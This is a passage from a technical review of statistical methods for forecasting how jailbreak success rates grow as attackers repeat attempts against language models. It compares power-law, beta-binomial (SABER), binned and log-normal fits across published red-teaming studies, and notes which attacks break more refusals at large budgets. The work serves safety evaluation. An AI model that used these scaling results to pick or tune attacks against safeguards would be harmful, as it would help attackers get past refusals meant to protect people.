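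A small group of hard requests can also set the exponent for a whole test set. Suppose that 90% of requests have p spread evenly between 0 and 1, which alone would give an exponent of 1, and the other 10% follow the Beta example. That 10% makes up 75% of the requests still unbroken after 100 attempts and 92% after 1,000, and the slope of the whole curve approaches 0.4. In a mix of groups with different exponents, the smallest exponent determines the slope when the number of attempts is large. Hughes and colleagues found that requests that are hard to break on one model tend to be hard on others, which suggests that part of the tail comes from the requests themselves.

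If a change to the attack or the model multiplies every p by the same factor m, N attempts achieve what mN attempts did before. The curve moves sideways, so a changes but b doesn't. A change alters b only if it scales p by a different factor for hard requests than for easy ones. If new safety training squared every p, for example, a chance of 1 in 10 would become 1 in 100, and 1 in 1,000 would become 1 in a million. This would halve b, so the surviving share would fall more slowly.

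Hughes and colleagues found that adding a long fixed opening to every altered request cut the number of attempts needed to reach an ASR of 74% on Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274. This comparison at a single ASR fits two explanations. The opening may have made every request about 22 times as likely to succeed on each attempt, in which case the exponent b would stay the same. Or it may have helped more with the easy requests than with the hard ones, in which case its advantage would shrink as the number of attempts grows.

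They also found that, with the same requests and judge, altering the inputs produced steeper lines than resending them unchanged on every model. This suggests that b depends on the attack, but a steeper line at small budgets doesn't prove that the tail is different. In the Beta example, multiplying every p by 0.01 lowers the slope of −log(ASR) between 1 and 10 attempts from 0.43 to 0.17, although the tail exponent is still 0.4. An attack that is weaker by the same factor on every request can therefore appear to have a smaller exponent.

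The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents between 0.256 and 0.492 for the six models that followed a power law on text. On the mathematics problems, the fitted exponent rose steadily with model size across the Pythia family, from 0.194 at 70 million parameters to 0.370 at 12 billion. Every Pythia model attempted the same problems, so the differences must come from the models, but part of the increase may again reflect the smaller models' low success rates.

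*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) shows theoretically how training could change the tail, using a simple linear model that predicts noisy numbers. An attempt succeeds if a fresh noisy value lands close enough to the model's prediction. An input can be hard because its values are very noisy or because the prediction is wrong. Each source has its own tail exponent, and the smaller one governs the curve.

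The predictions improve with more training data, so the exponent rises until it reaches a limit set by the noise in the test data. After that, more training still lowers the failure rate but no longer makes the curve steeper. Levi found similar behavior in simulations, in a test on images that people label inconsistently, and in a test on school mathematics. None of these experiments involved refusals, and safety training aims to make p smaller, not larger. The results support the idea that an exponent can depend on both the model and the test set, but we can't use them to predict how safety training changes b.

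The theorems also don't explain why p should have a power-law tail. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who build test sets deliberately include problems with a wide range of difficulty, and that researchers tend to be more interested in results that form a neat pattern. If either is right, the power law is partly due to how people choose test sets and results, and a real attacker's requests need not follow it. A test set restricted to one kind of harm could have a different exponent or no power law at all.

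The evidence about the tail also comes from few requests. After 10,000 attempts, only 35 of the 159 remained unbroken on Sonnet and 18 on GPT-4o. These are too few to easily distinguish a true power law from a density that only resembles one over the range tested, such as the log-normal in Biroli's model. With a log-normal, the exponent drifts slowly as N grows.

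## Predicting large budgets from small tests

Direct estimates of ASR@N are only possible up to n, the number of attempts recorded per request. Forecasts for larger budgets depend on assumptions about the requests where every attempt has failed so far, and the main methods make different assumptions.

The earlier Beta example (α = 0.4, β = 4) is useful for checking predictions because its true curve can be calculated from a formula. The ASR is 73.6% after 100 attempts, 89.4% after 1,000 and 95.8% after 10,000. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts per request, on enough requests that sampling error is negligible, and wants to predict the rest of the curve.

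### Extending a straight line

The simplest method is to fit a straight line to the average curve, as Hughes and colleagues did, and extend it. In the Beta example, the line through the values at 10 and 100 attempts predicts 96.5% at 10,000, which is close to the true value.

Kazdan and colleagues nevertheless list four flaws in fitting a line this way. One is that the points on the curve aren't independent, because they all come from the same recorded attempts. For a single request with some successes and some failures, the estimate at any one N determines the estimates at all the others. A curve with 100 points therefore contains much less information than 100 separate measurements, so ordinary regression gives error margins that are too narrow.

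The points also differ in precision. If p is 0.01 and the record has 100 attempts, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1 percentage point at N = 1 and 48 points at N = 100. Ordinary regression gives both estimates the same weight. Taking logarithms changes these spreads but doesn't make them equal.

A more careful regression could deal with both problems. It couldn't deal with the other two, which are that the curve may not follow a power law at all, and that a curve which does so at large N may look different at small N. Kazdan and colleagues illustrate the last point with a sum of two power laws. Suppose the surviving share is

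0.95N^(−0.6) + 0.05N^(−0.1)

Up to 100 attempts, the first term is larger, and the slope between 10 and 100 is about 0.48. A line with this slope predicts that 0.1% of requests are still refused after a million attempts. The true figure is 1.3%, because by then almost all the remaining requests come from the second term. Measuring the first 100 attempts more precisely would not correct this error.

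When Kazdan and colleagues tested regression on real data, it often predicted success rates above 100%. They used a power law in the success rate itself. In the Beta example, a power law through the values at 10 and 100 attempts predicts 133% at 1,000. The usual formula, which Hughes and colleagues fitted, is −log(ASR) = aN^(−b). It can never give an ASR above 100%, so this result doesn't count against it. Kazdan and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that their version of the regression is poor, but it doesn't show how much better their own method is than the usual formula.

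### Plugging in the observed rates

Another method puts each request's observed rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^N and averages over the requests.

This treats every request with no success as unbreakable. In the Beta example, 26.4% of requests have no success in 100 attempts, so the forecast cannot exceed 73.6% for any N. It nearly reaches this ceiling at N = 1,000, because a request with even one success in 100 attempts has an estimated p of at least 0.01 and so is almost certain to break. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost the same as the result at 100 attempts, and is 16 points too low.

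### Sorting the observed rates into bins

Schaeffer and colleagues avoid this by fitting a distribution of p to the whole test set. They again start with the observed rates, but treat a request with no successes as having an unknown p between 0 and about 1/n. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, with these requests in the lowest bin, and count the requests in each. Then they choose the parameters of a Beta or similar distribution that make these counts most probable. The fitted distribution gives the exponent b, and putting the distribution into the integral for the surviving share gives a forecast at any N.

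On simulated data with a known exponent b, the binned fit estimated b with about ten times less relative error than a straight-line fit. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts to reach the same accuracy.

Kazdan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later found that the binned fit puts too many requests near zero. They showed this with 10,000 simulated requests whose p was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they attribute it to the widths of the bins. The method also ignores chance variation in the observed rates. If every request had a p of 0.02, for example, 13% of them would still have no success in 100 attempts, and the fit would tend to place that 13% below 0.01.

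Too many requests near zero means too many predicted survivors. On real data, the binned fit consistently underestimated the success rate at large N.

Kazdan and colleagues also object to how the method sets the largest possible p, which is to multiply the highest observed rate by (n + 1)/n. That rule resembles one for uniformly distributed values, and nobody has shown that it suits a Beta distribution. They worked out a sounder way to estimate the maximum, but found that including a maximum didn't improve the forecasts.

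### Fitting the counts directly

The method that Kazdan and colleagues prefer skips the observed rates and works with the counts. If p follows a Beta distribution, the probability that a randomly chosen request has c successes in n attempts is

C(n, c) × Be(c + α, n − c + β) / Be(α, β)

where Be(x, y) stands for Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). This is the beta-binomial distribution. The tester multiplies these probabilities over all requests and finds the α and β that make the product as large as possible, a procedure called maximum likelihood. The forecast is then

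ASR@N = 1 − Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

and α is the exponent b at large N.

A request with no successes now needs no special treatment. Its p might be 0.01, with every attempt failing by chance, or it might be 0.00001, and the formula weights each possible p by how common it is under the fitted distribution. The method recovers the true curve in the Beta example, as expected, because the example satisfies the method's assumption exactly.

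The beta-binomial fit also works when the number of attempts differs between requests, even if that number depends on earlier results. Kazdan and colleagues show that a rule for choosing the next request only multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't involve α or β, so the best fit stays the same. The same argument covers a rule that stops at the first success. Early stopping makes the observed success rate c/n too high on average, but the fit remains valid, so the method suits Best-of-N records.

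In one simulation, Kazdan and colleagues used 256 attempts, four on each of 64 requests, to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts per request. The root mean squared error was about 0.4 percentage points for the beta-binomial fit and 17 for the binned fit. However, the values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is the Beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the simulated data matched the beta-binomial fit's assumption.

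They also tested the methods on real records of attempts at mathematics problems, programming problems and jailbreaks. In the main comparison, each method used 10,000 attempts across a whole test set, which is fewer than 100 per request, to predict success rates at up to 1,000 attempts per request. The beta-binomial forecasts were closest to the measured curves, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

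The beta-binomial method used a rule that favors hard requests to allocate its attempts, while the other methods spread theirs evenly, so this comparison mixes the effect of the fit with the effect of the rule. It is also unclear where the jailbreak data came from. The paper describes them as 10,000 attempts on every request from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and credits the Best-of-N study by Hughes and colleagues. But that study used HarmBench and stopped at the first success.

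Kazdan and colleagues add that developers need forecasts for budgets several orders of magnitude larger than 10,000, the largest they could check with their records. They think fitting a power law might be more workable with that much more data. They also warn that the forecast may not reach the true ASR even with unlimited attempts on each request, because the real values of p need not follow a Beta distribution.

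### Starting from a measured point

Feng and colleagues use the same beta-binomial fit in a method they call SABER, but take only the exponent from it. At large N the surviving share is close to a constant times N^(−b). Dividing its value at N by its value at n removes the constant, which leaves

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) (n/N)^b

The curve now passes through the measured ASR@n, even where the Beta distribution doesn't fit the data perfectly. Feng and colleagues found that this anchored version was the most accurate in most settings. A version that takes both parameters from the fit did better when the number of attempts varied between requests and the budgets were small.

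Suppose the ASR is 60% after 100 attempts and b is 0.5. At 10,000 attempts, (100/10,000)^0.5 is 0.1, so the surviving share falls from 40% to 4% and the predicted ASR is 96%.

The formula can also be turned around to give the number of attempts needed for a target success rate τ:

N = n [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/b)

For a target of 95%, the surviving share has to fall from 40% to 5%, which is a factor of 8. With b = 0.5 this takes 100 × 8², or 6,400, attempts. With b = 0.3 it takes 102,400, and the predicted ASR at 10,000 attempts is only 90%. (The paper's text says that a small exponent means a rapid rise in risk and a modest budget. Its formula gives the opposite, as these numbers show.)

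Feng and colleagues derive a confidence interval from the standard error of b, written SE. The two ends of the 95% interval are

1 − (1 − ASR@n) (n/N)^(b ± 1.96 SE)

If SE is 0.05 in the example with b = 0.5, the predicted ASR at 10,000 attempts lies between 93.7% and 97.5%. The number of attempts needed to reach 95% has a much wider range, from about 3,200 to 17,600. Both ranges are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in ASR@n and in the choice of the Beta distribution.

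### How accurate SABER was

To test the method, Feng and colleagues combined three attacks, two target models and two automated judges. The first attack makes random text changes like those in Best-of-N. The second, ADV-LLM, is a model trained to write text that is added to a request, and the third, Jailbreak-R1, is a reasoning model trained to rewrite requests. The target models were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. One judge is a classifier released with HarmBench, and the other is GPT-4.1-mini with written instructions.

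For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts on every HarmBench request, of which there were 159. They drew 100 attempts per request at random, predicted ASR@1,000 from those alone, and compared the prediction with the value calculated from all 10,000 attempts. They repeated this five times. The table gives the average results for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Attack | Judge | Measured ASR@1,000 | Observed rates plugged in | SABER |
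|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.2% | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| Random text changes | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random text changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | HarmBench classifier | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 98.4% | 90.3% | 97.9% |

Over all 12 combinations, SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for plugging in the observed rates.

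The comparison makes SABER look better than it should, because the rival method can hardly predict any rise after 100 attempts. A straight line would have been a harder test. Feng and colleagues included one among their own variants and found it less accurate than the anchored formula, but they left it out of their main comparison. The forecasts also extend to only ten times as many attempts as the data cover. In half of the combinations, the measured ASR was above 97%, which leaves little room for a large error in percentage points.

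The errors look larger when measured by the share of requests that survive. For random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini with the second judge, SABER predicted that 17.5% of requests would survive, but only 11.4% did. It underestimated attack success in nine of the 12 combinations and overestimated it in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency but can't yet explain it.

More data made the predictions more accurate. Raising n from 50 to 200 reduced the mean error at N = 1,000 from 2.3 to 1.3 points, while using only 40 of the 159 requests raised it from 1.7 to 2.9 points at n = 100. The inverted formula, which predicts how many attempts are needed to reach a given ASR, was given an easier test. In three cases with n = 200, it predicted that an ASR of 95% would take 466 attempts (measured: 484), 382 (measured: 320) and 197 (measured: 223).

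The Beta distribution passed Feng and colleagues' statistical tests of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, failed in two and was borderline in one. The borderline combination also had the largest forecast error. The failures may come from an unusually large number of requests with p near 0 or near 1. A pass is weaker evidence than it seems, because distributions that differ only at very small p produce almost the same counts. Biroli's log-normal, for instance, has a different tail from the Beta.

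### Attacks that change places

Two attacks with different exponents can also switch rank as the number of attempts grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, random text changes overtook ADV-LLM by the fifteenth attempt. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

The fitted distributions explain why. For ADV-LLM, α is 0.16 and β is 0.44, which puts many requests near p = 1 and many others near p = 0. The attack tends either to work quickly or hardly at all. For the random changes, α is 0.37 and β is 2.14. Their average p is only 15%, compared with 27% for ADV-LLM, but fewer requests are close to zero. At large N, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the surviving share by about 2.3 for the random changes and by only 1.4 for ADV-LLM. (The fitted curves cross at about nine attempts, somewhat earlier than the measured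 ones.)

A tester who compares attacks at one attempt per request and extrapolates only the most successful one could therefore choose the wrong attack. Fitting a curve to each attack requires more attempts, but 15 per request would have been enough to show the reversal here.

### Where to spend the attempts

A tester with a fixed total number of attempts must choose how many requests to spread them across. In simulations with 10,000 attempts and the same α and β as the Beta example, Feng and colleagues estimated the exponent most precisely with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests. The choice mattered less on real data. With about 800 attempts in total, the mean error was 3.0 points for 80 requests with 10 attempts each, 3.5 for 40 requests with 20 each, and 3.4 for 159 requests with five each.

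Kazdan and colleagues instead adjust the allocation as results come in. They give each new attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far and break ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. An easy request soon succeeds and then gets no more attempts until every other request has succeeded. Most of the budget therefore goes to the hard requests, which determine the curve at large N.

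The reasoning behind this comes from a calculation for the method that plugs in observed rates. If the tester somehow knew every p in advance, and had a large number of attempts to spend, the forecast at N would vary least when each request's share of the attempts was proportional to

√(p (1 − p)^(2N−1))

This is largest at p = 1/(2N). For a forecast at N = 1,000, requests with a p of 0.0005 should get the most attempts. A request with a p of 0.01 should get about 1/3,000 as many, because it will almost certainly break within 1,000 attempts. One with a p of 0.00001 should get about a quarter as many, because it will almost certainly survive. The rule of always choosing the hardest request doesn't give fewer attempts to requests that will almost certainly survive, so it can use a large part of the budget on requests that hardly affect the forecast.

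In the simulation with 64 requests, the rule reduced the typical error of the beta-binomial fit from 0.4 to 0.2 points, and that of the binned fit from 17 to 5. It helped most when there were a few very hard requests among many easy ones. When most requests are hard, the rule distributes attempts almost evenly and so helps little. In another simulation, half of the requests had a p of 0.3 and the other half could never succeed. With attempts spread evenly, a small test couldn't distinguish impossible requests from merely hard ones, and the forecasts were too high. Concentrating attempts on the unbroken half corrected the forecasts much sooner. Kazdan and colleagues found it difficult to isolate the rule's benefit on real data.

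### What the counts leave open

All of these forecasts assume something about the distribution of p, and testing more requests doesn't remove the need for that assumption. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts per request generally don't determine the ASR at more than n attempts, even with unlimited requests.

Two distributions of p, the chance that a single attempt on a request succeeds, can give the same results in a small test but very different results at a large budget. Suppose a tester makes three attempts on each request. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quarter of the requests will have no successes, a quarter will have one, a quarter two and a quarter three. The result is the same if half of the requests have a p of about 0.211 and the other half about 0.789. After 100 attempts, however, about 1% of the requests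 will still have no successes in the first case, compared with about one in 40 billion in the second.

The probability of each count is a polynomial in p of degree n, so the counts determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. The surviving share at N is the average of (1 − p)^N, which also involves higher powers of p when N is greater than n.

Some limits hold for any distribution of p. If a share s of requests survives n attempts, the share that survives a larger number N is at most s and at least s^(N/n). It equals the lower limit when every request has the same p. In the example with an ASR of 60% after 100 attempts, these limits allow an ASR anywhere from 60% to practically 100% after 10,000, so the precision of the 96% forecast comes from the assumed curve.

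The full set of counts can narrow the range considerably. Singh and Singh calculated the effect using the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues had recorded for mathematics and programming. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model left 3.1% of the MATH problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Counts from 16 attempts per problem would be consistent with any value from 0.003% to 7.6%, while counts from 64 attempts would narrow the range to 3.08%–3.19%.

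Those ranges assume the tester knows the exact proportion of problems with each count, which would take an unlimited number of similar problems. With only 128 problems, chance makes the real uncertainty larger. The results still qualify the advice to make about 10 attempts on each of many requests. That allocation estimates α and β precisely if the Beta distribution is right, but it provides little protection if the distribution is wrong.

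Singh and Singh also tested the beta-binomial fit itself, using counts from 64 attempts to forecast results at 1,000. On the MATH problems, it predicted that the 70-billion-parameter model would leave 4.3% unsolved, compared with an estimate of 3.0% from the full record, adjusted here for chance in the observed rates. For the smaller Llama 3 model, it predicted 8.7%, compared with 6.6%. Both forecasts underestimated success, as most of SABER's did.

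On a set of 127 school mathematics problems, the forecast was wrong in the other direction. The larger model solved 126 problems on more than 20% of attempts, but solved the remaining one only 13 times in 10,000. A smooth Beta curve fitted to the easy problems gives almost no probability to a problem that hard. It predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the share calculated from the full record was about 0.2%, and the forecast was too low by a factor of at least 85. The predicted success rate, however, was off by only 0.2 percentage points.

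## When the curve is not a power law

Forecasts for large budgets depend on requests that almost never succeed in a small test. In the Beta example (α = 0.4, β = 4), 4.8% of requests have a p below 0.0001, or about eight in a test set of 159.

Suppose those eight requests all had a p of 0.0001 instead, or all had a p of zero. After 100 attempts on each, a tester should expect 0.02 successes among them in the original population, 0.08 if every p is 0.0001, and none if every p is zero. In all three cases, the tester will almost always record no successes and therefore make the same forecast.

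Much longer tests run into the same problem. Even with 10,000 attempts per problem, Kazdan and colleagues couldn't measure a p below about 0.0001.

### Four populations that agree at 100 attempts

Changing p for the hardest 4.8% of requests gives two new populations whose tails differ from the original's and from each other. In the original, the surviving share follows a power law. Raising p to 0.0001 for the hardest requests sets a minimum p above zero, and lowering it to zero makes those requests unbreakable.

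A fourth population has a log-normal tail, meaning the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. Its median p is 0.03 and its standard deviation is a factor of ten, so about two thirds of requests have a p between 0.003 and 0.3. (Any value above 1 counts as 1.) Between 10 and 100 attempts, this population's surviving share stays within about two percentage points of the original population's. With 159 requests, the standard error is three to four points, so the curve alone could not reliably distinguish the two populations.

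The table gives the surviving share in each population.

| Tail | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 26% | 10.6% | 4.2% | 0.67% |
| Smallest p is 0.0001 | 26% | 10.3% | 2.3% | practically 0% |
| Hardest 4.8% have p = 0 | 26% | 10.8% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Log-normal | 26% | 6.2% | 0.7% | 0.0007% |

A tester who extends the curve from 100 attempts with an exponent of 0.4 predicts that 0.66% of requests will survive a million attempts. This forecast is nearly right for the power law. It is far too high if the smallest value of p is 0.0001, because the true share is then about e^(−100) times 4.8%. For the log-normal population, the forecast is almost a thousand times too high. If the hardest requests are unbreakable, it is about seven times too low.

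A power-law forecast therefore underestimates the attacker when the tail is thinner than a power law, and overestimates the attacker when some requests can never break. The errors in ASR look small, since the forecast is 99.3% and the true values range from 95.2% to practically 100%. The difference matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model will keep refusing a particular dangerous request. Almost 5% of requests in one population are permanently safe from this attack, while every request in another breaks within about 100,000 attempts.

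Real tests could have any of these tails. The smallest p could be above zero because an attack is strong enough to work occasionally on every request, or because the judge wrongly flags a small share of harmless answers. Schaeffer and colleagues work out an example where the density of p is proportional to 1/p between a lower limit m and some upper limit. The surviving share is then roughly proportional to (1 − m)^N / N, so the exponential factor eventually dominates.

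The curve would plateau if the attack never worked on some requests, for instance because the model didn't know the answer. Some of the original Best-of-N curves flattened at large N after people corrected the judge's verdicts. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four kinds of attack and uses an exponential curve that levels off to describe how success grows with the attacker's computing resources.

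A tail can also be thinner than a power law even when p can be arbitrarily close to zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) extends the theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues to densities that, near zero, are at most a constant times exp(−c/p^a) for some positive a and c. For these densities, the surviving share falls faster than any power of N. The log-normal density vanishes too slowly to meet this condition, but it still vanishes faster than any power of p, and its surviving share also eventually falls faster than any power law.

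### Why the log-normal exponent drifts

The requests that still fail after N attempts are roughly those with a per-attempt success probability p below 1/N. If p has a power-law tail, each tenfold increase in N jailbreaks the same fraction of the remaining requests.

With a log-normal tail, each step removes a larger fraction than the last, because a bell curve thins out faster farther from its center. About 16% of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation below the center and 2.3% lies more than two below, a sevenfold drop. From three standard deviations to four, the share falls by a factor of more than 40.

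The local exponent is the slope of the surviving share on log-log axes at a given N, with the sign reversed. In the log-normal example it is about 0.5 at 100 attempts, 0.8 at 1,000, 1.1 at 10,000 and 1.9 at a million. At very large N it is roughly

log(N × median p) / σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of p. The exponent keeps rising as N grows, and it rises faster when the requests are more alike in difficulty.

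A rising exponent doesn't by itself rule out a power law. In the Beta example, the slope of the surviving share rises from 0.19 to 0.40 at small N before it settles. To tell whether a curve follows a power law, a tester has to see whether the exponent stops rising.

### An exponential factor under strong attacks

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that, with no attack or a weak one, the surviving share follows a power law as the same request is sampled repeatedly. When a strong attack adds specially constructed text to the request, the power law is multiplied by an exponential factor.

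Their theorem explains how this can happen. Let m be the smallest p that requests can have, and let μ = −log(1 − m), which is very close to m when m is small. The chance that one answer is safe is 1 − p, and its largest possible value is e^(−μ). Suppose that the share of requests whose 1 − p lies within a small relative distance ε of that maximum is about cε^ν, where c and ν are constants. Then at large N

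surviving share ≈ c Γ(ν + 1) N^(−ν) e^(−μN)

One can see why by writing the chance of surviving N attempts as a product:

(1 − p)^N = e^(−μN) × [(1 − p) / e^(−μ)]^N

The first factor is the same for every request. The second factor behaves as if the smallest p were zero, so its average is a power law for the reasons given earlier. If m is zero, μ is also zero, and only the power law remains.

The local exponent of this curve is ν + μN. With ν = 0.4 and μ = 0.0001, it is 0.41 at 100 attempts, 0.5 at 1,000, 1.4 at 10,000 and about 100 at a million. A test with 100 attempts per request would have almost no chance of detecting the exponential factor.

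Halder and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models from two open families, Llama and OLMo, on AdvBench and other sets of requests, with the small model Mistral 7B as judge. They compared plain requests with attacks, in which two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, added text designed to weaken refusals. Under attack, the plot of log(−log ASR) against log N was far from straight for Llama 3.2 3B but stayed roughly straight for a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5. They conclude that the shape depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

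They also offer a mechanism, using a simplified model from the physics of disordered magnets. In this model, possible answers fall into clusters, some of which are unsafe, and an attack shifts probability toward the unsafe clusters. A weak shift leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, so the values of p still extend down to zero. A strong shift gives even the safest request some minimum chance of an unsafe answer. The simplified model generates strings of binary symbols instead of words, so it shows the mechanism is possible but not that it operates in language models.

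### A log-normal account of Best-of-N

Biroli argues instead that there is no fixed exponent. In this account, each request has a barrier to unsafe answers, and p falls exponentially as the barrier rises. Part of the barrier is fixed for each request, and the rest varies between altered versions of it. Averaging over the versions gives each request an effective barrier of −log p. If these effective barriers are normally distributed across requests, p is log-normal.

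The full model has five parameters and also covers an attacker who asks for several answers to each altered version. For one answer per version, only the mean and standard deviation of the effective barrier matter. With the same five parameters for all 400 requests, the model reproduced the success rates measured on one language model with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting two parameters to each request separately, 800 in all, reduced the error only to 3.4 points.

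Biroli fitted the model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including one base model without instruction training. Biroli tuned the attack's random noise separately for each language model, aiming for a median p between 1% and 5%.

The fits show how much the spread of difficulty matters. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher median p than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 6% compared with 5%, but its barriers varied more than three times as much. According to the fits, about 1.4% of requests to Llama have a p below 0.001, compared with almost none for Qwen. Llama is therefore slightly easier to break on a typical request but harder to break on the whole set, given many attempts. The noise levels differed, so this isn't a fair ranking of the models' safety.

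### Forecasts to 10,000 attempts

Biroli tested forecasts up to 10,000 attempts only on the two instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 400 requests from AdvBench. The fit used 100 altered versions of each request, and a separate run then took one answer to each of 10,000 new versions.

The log-normal fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 answers per request, so the step from 100 to 10,000 is smaller than it sounds. Those answers give much more information about small values of p than 100 attempts would. The results support the log-normal shape, but they don't show that 100 attempts are enough to forecast 10,000.

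Biroli compared the log-normal forecast with the Beta fit used in SABER and with a plain power law, both fitted to the same 100 versions. The table shows the typical factor by which each forecast missed the surviving share between 100 and 10,000 attempts. A factor of 1 is a perfect forecast. Granite and HarmBench are automated judges, and under "both", an answer counts as a success only if the two agree.

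| Model | Judge | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | Granite | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3B | Both | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 7B | Granite | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 7B | HarmBench | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | Both | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The log-normal forecast was best in all six cases. The Beta fit did about as well as a plain power law on the larger model, and its average error never exceeded a factor of two.

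A log-normal tail could also help explain why SABER's forecasts of attack success were too low in most of the tests by Feng and colleagues. If the true tail is thinner than a Beta distribution's, the forecast will overestimate how many requests remain unbroken. Nobody has shown that this is the cause in their data.

How the fit handled requests with no successful attempts mattered as much as the choice of curve. An earlier version of Biroli's method fitted each request separately and dropped those with fewer than three successes. On the 7-billion-parameter model, with both judges required to agree, its typical error was a factor of 1.7, which is worse than the plain power law. The later version keeps requests with no successes and treats their p as unknown but probably low, and its typical error was a factor of 1.05.

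The larger Qwen model provides the clearest evidence against a fixed exponent, because no single request made up more than half of the surviving share until after 5,000 attempts. With HarmBench as judge, the local exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.24 at 100, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. The log-normal fit gave 0.13, 0.23, 0.48 and 0.63 at the same points. A power law in −log(ASR), fitted up to 100 attempts, allows the exponent of the surviving share to rise a little, but that exponent never exceeded 0.28.

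On the smaller Qwen model, with Granite as judge, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. This rise is larger but is weaker evidence for the log-normal, because by then a single request had begun to dominate the curve.

Biroli also fitted the log-normal model on a random half of the requests and predicted the other half. With the stricter judgments, its forecasts were typically off by 5% to 16%, compared with 27% to 61% for the Beta fit. But with Granite on the smaller model, the log-normal forecast for the held-out half was off by a factor of almost three, and the Beta forecast by almost four. There were only 200 requests, so one or two determined the end of the curve.

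A second set, 200 HarmBench requests sent to the smaller model, gave a similar result with Granite as judge. The log-normal forecast missed by a factor of 1.3, the Beta forecast by 1.5 and the power law by 6. Under stricter judging, 86 of the 200 requests remained unbroken after 1,950 attempts when only the HarmBench judge had to count a success, and 135 when both judges did. Those curves fell so little that all the methods forecast them almost equally well.

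### When one request takes over

Biroli thinks that the exponential regime reported by Halder and colleagues comes from the limited number of requests in a test set. With P requests, the surviving share is an average of P separate exponentials:

surviving share = [(1 − p₁)^N + (1 − p₂)^N + … + (1 − p_P)^N] / P

Each term shrinks at its own rate, and the term for the hardest request shrinks most slowly. If its p is m, then at large enough N the other terms are negligible and

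surviving share ≈ (1 − m)^N / P

The curve eventually falls exponentially, whatever distribution the requests came from. This begins at around 1/m attempts, where m is the hardest request's chance of success per attempt, because by then even that request is likely to have succeeded. From then on, the curve describes how many attempts that one request takes and contains almost no information about the wider population of requests.

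On the smaller Qwen model with Granite as judge, the hardest of the 400 requests had a p of about 0.009, so the takeover came at 111 attempts. The local exponent of a single exponential is close to mN, where m is this lowest p, which gives about 90 at 10,000 attempts. Biroli measured a rise in the local exponent from about 2 to around 100. With HarmBench as judge, the takeover lay beyond 10,000 attempts, at about 20,000 according to the fitted model.

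Biroli then drew random subsets of the requests and plotted their curves. Each subset followed the log-normal curve until its hardest request dominated. This happened at larger N in larger subsets, as the finite-set explanation predicts.

### What would separate the two explanations

Halder and colleagues and Biroli agree that a smallest p produces an exponential fall, but they disagree about where it comes from. In Halder and colleagues' account, a strong attack gives every possible request a minimum chance of success. In Biroli's, the smallest p belongs to the hardest request that happened to be in the test set, and requests outside it could be much harder.

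The distinction matters when the worst request isn't in the test set. If a strong attack really has a minimum p, an attacker who can make several times 1/m attempts will probably succeed on any request. But if the minimum comes only from the choice of test requests, the same number of attempts may fail on a harder request.

The curve changes shape between weak and strong attacks even though the set of requests stays the same. This fits Halder and colleagues' explanation, but the finite-set explanation also predicts it. A stronger attack raises p on most requests, including the hardest, so the exponential fall begins after fewer attempts, within the tested range. A stronger model lowers p and moves the fall beyond that range. GPT-Turbo-4.5 could therefore have stayed on a power law only because the test ended before the fall began.

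A better reason to believe Halder and colleagues is that their mechanism is plausible. An attack that suppresses refusals in general, instead of finding a lucky wording for each request, might well leave no request completely safe. They also plotted the distribution of 1 − p for Llama 3.2 3B and found that the GCG attack moved its upper edge. But any finite set of requests has a largest value of 1 − p, so this plot can't show that a limit applies to requests outside the set.

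A larger test set would help separate the explanations. A tester could keep the model, attack and judge fixed, add many requests of the same kind, and record the N at which the exponential fall begins. If the attack has a true minimum p, this N will stop changing once the set includes requests near that minimum. Otherwise, it will keep increasing as the set grows.

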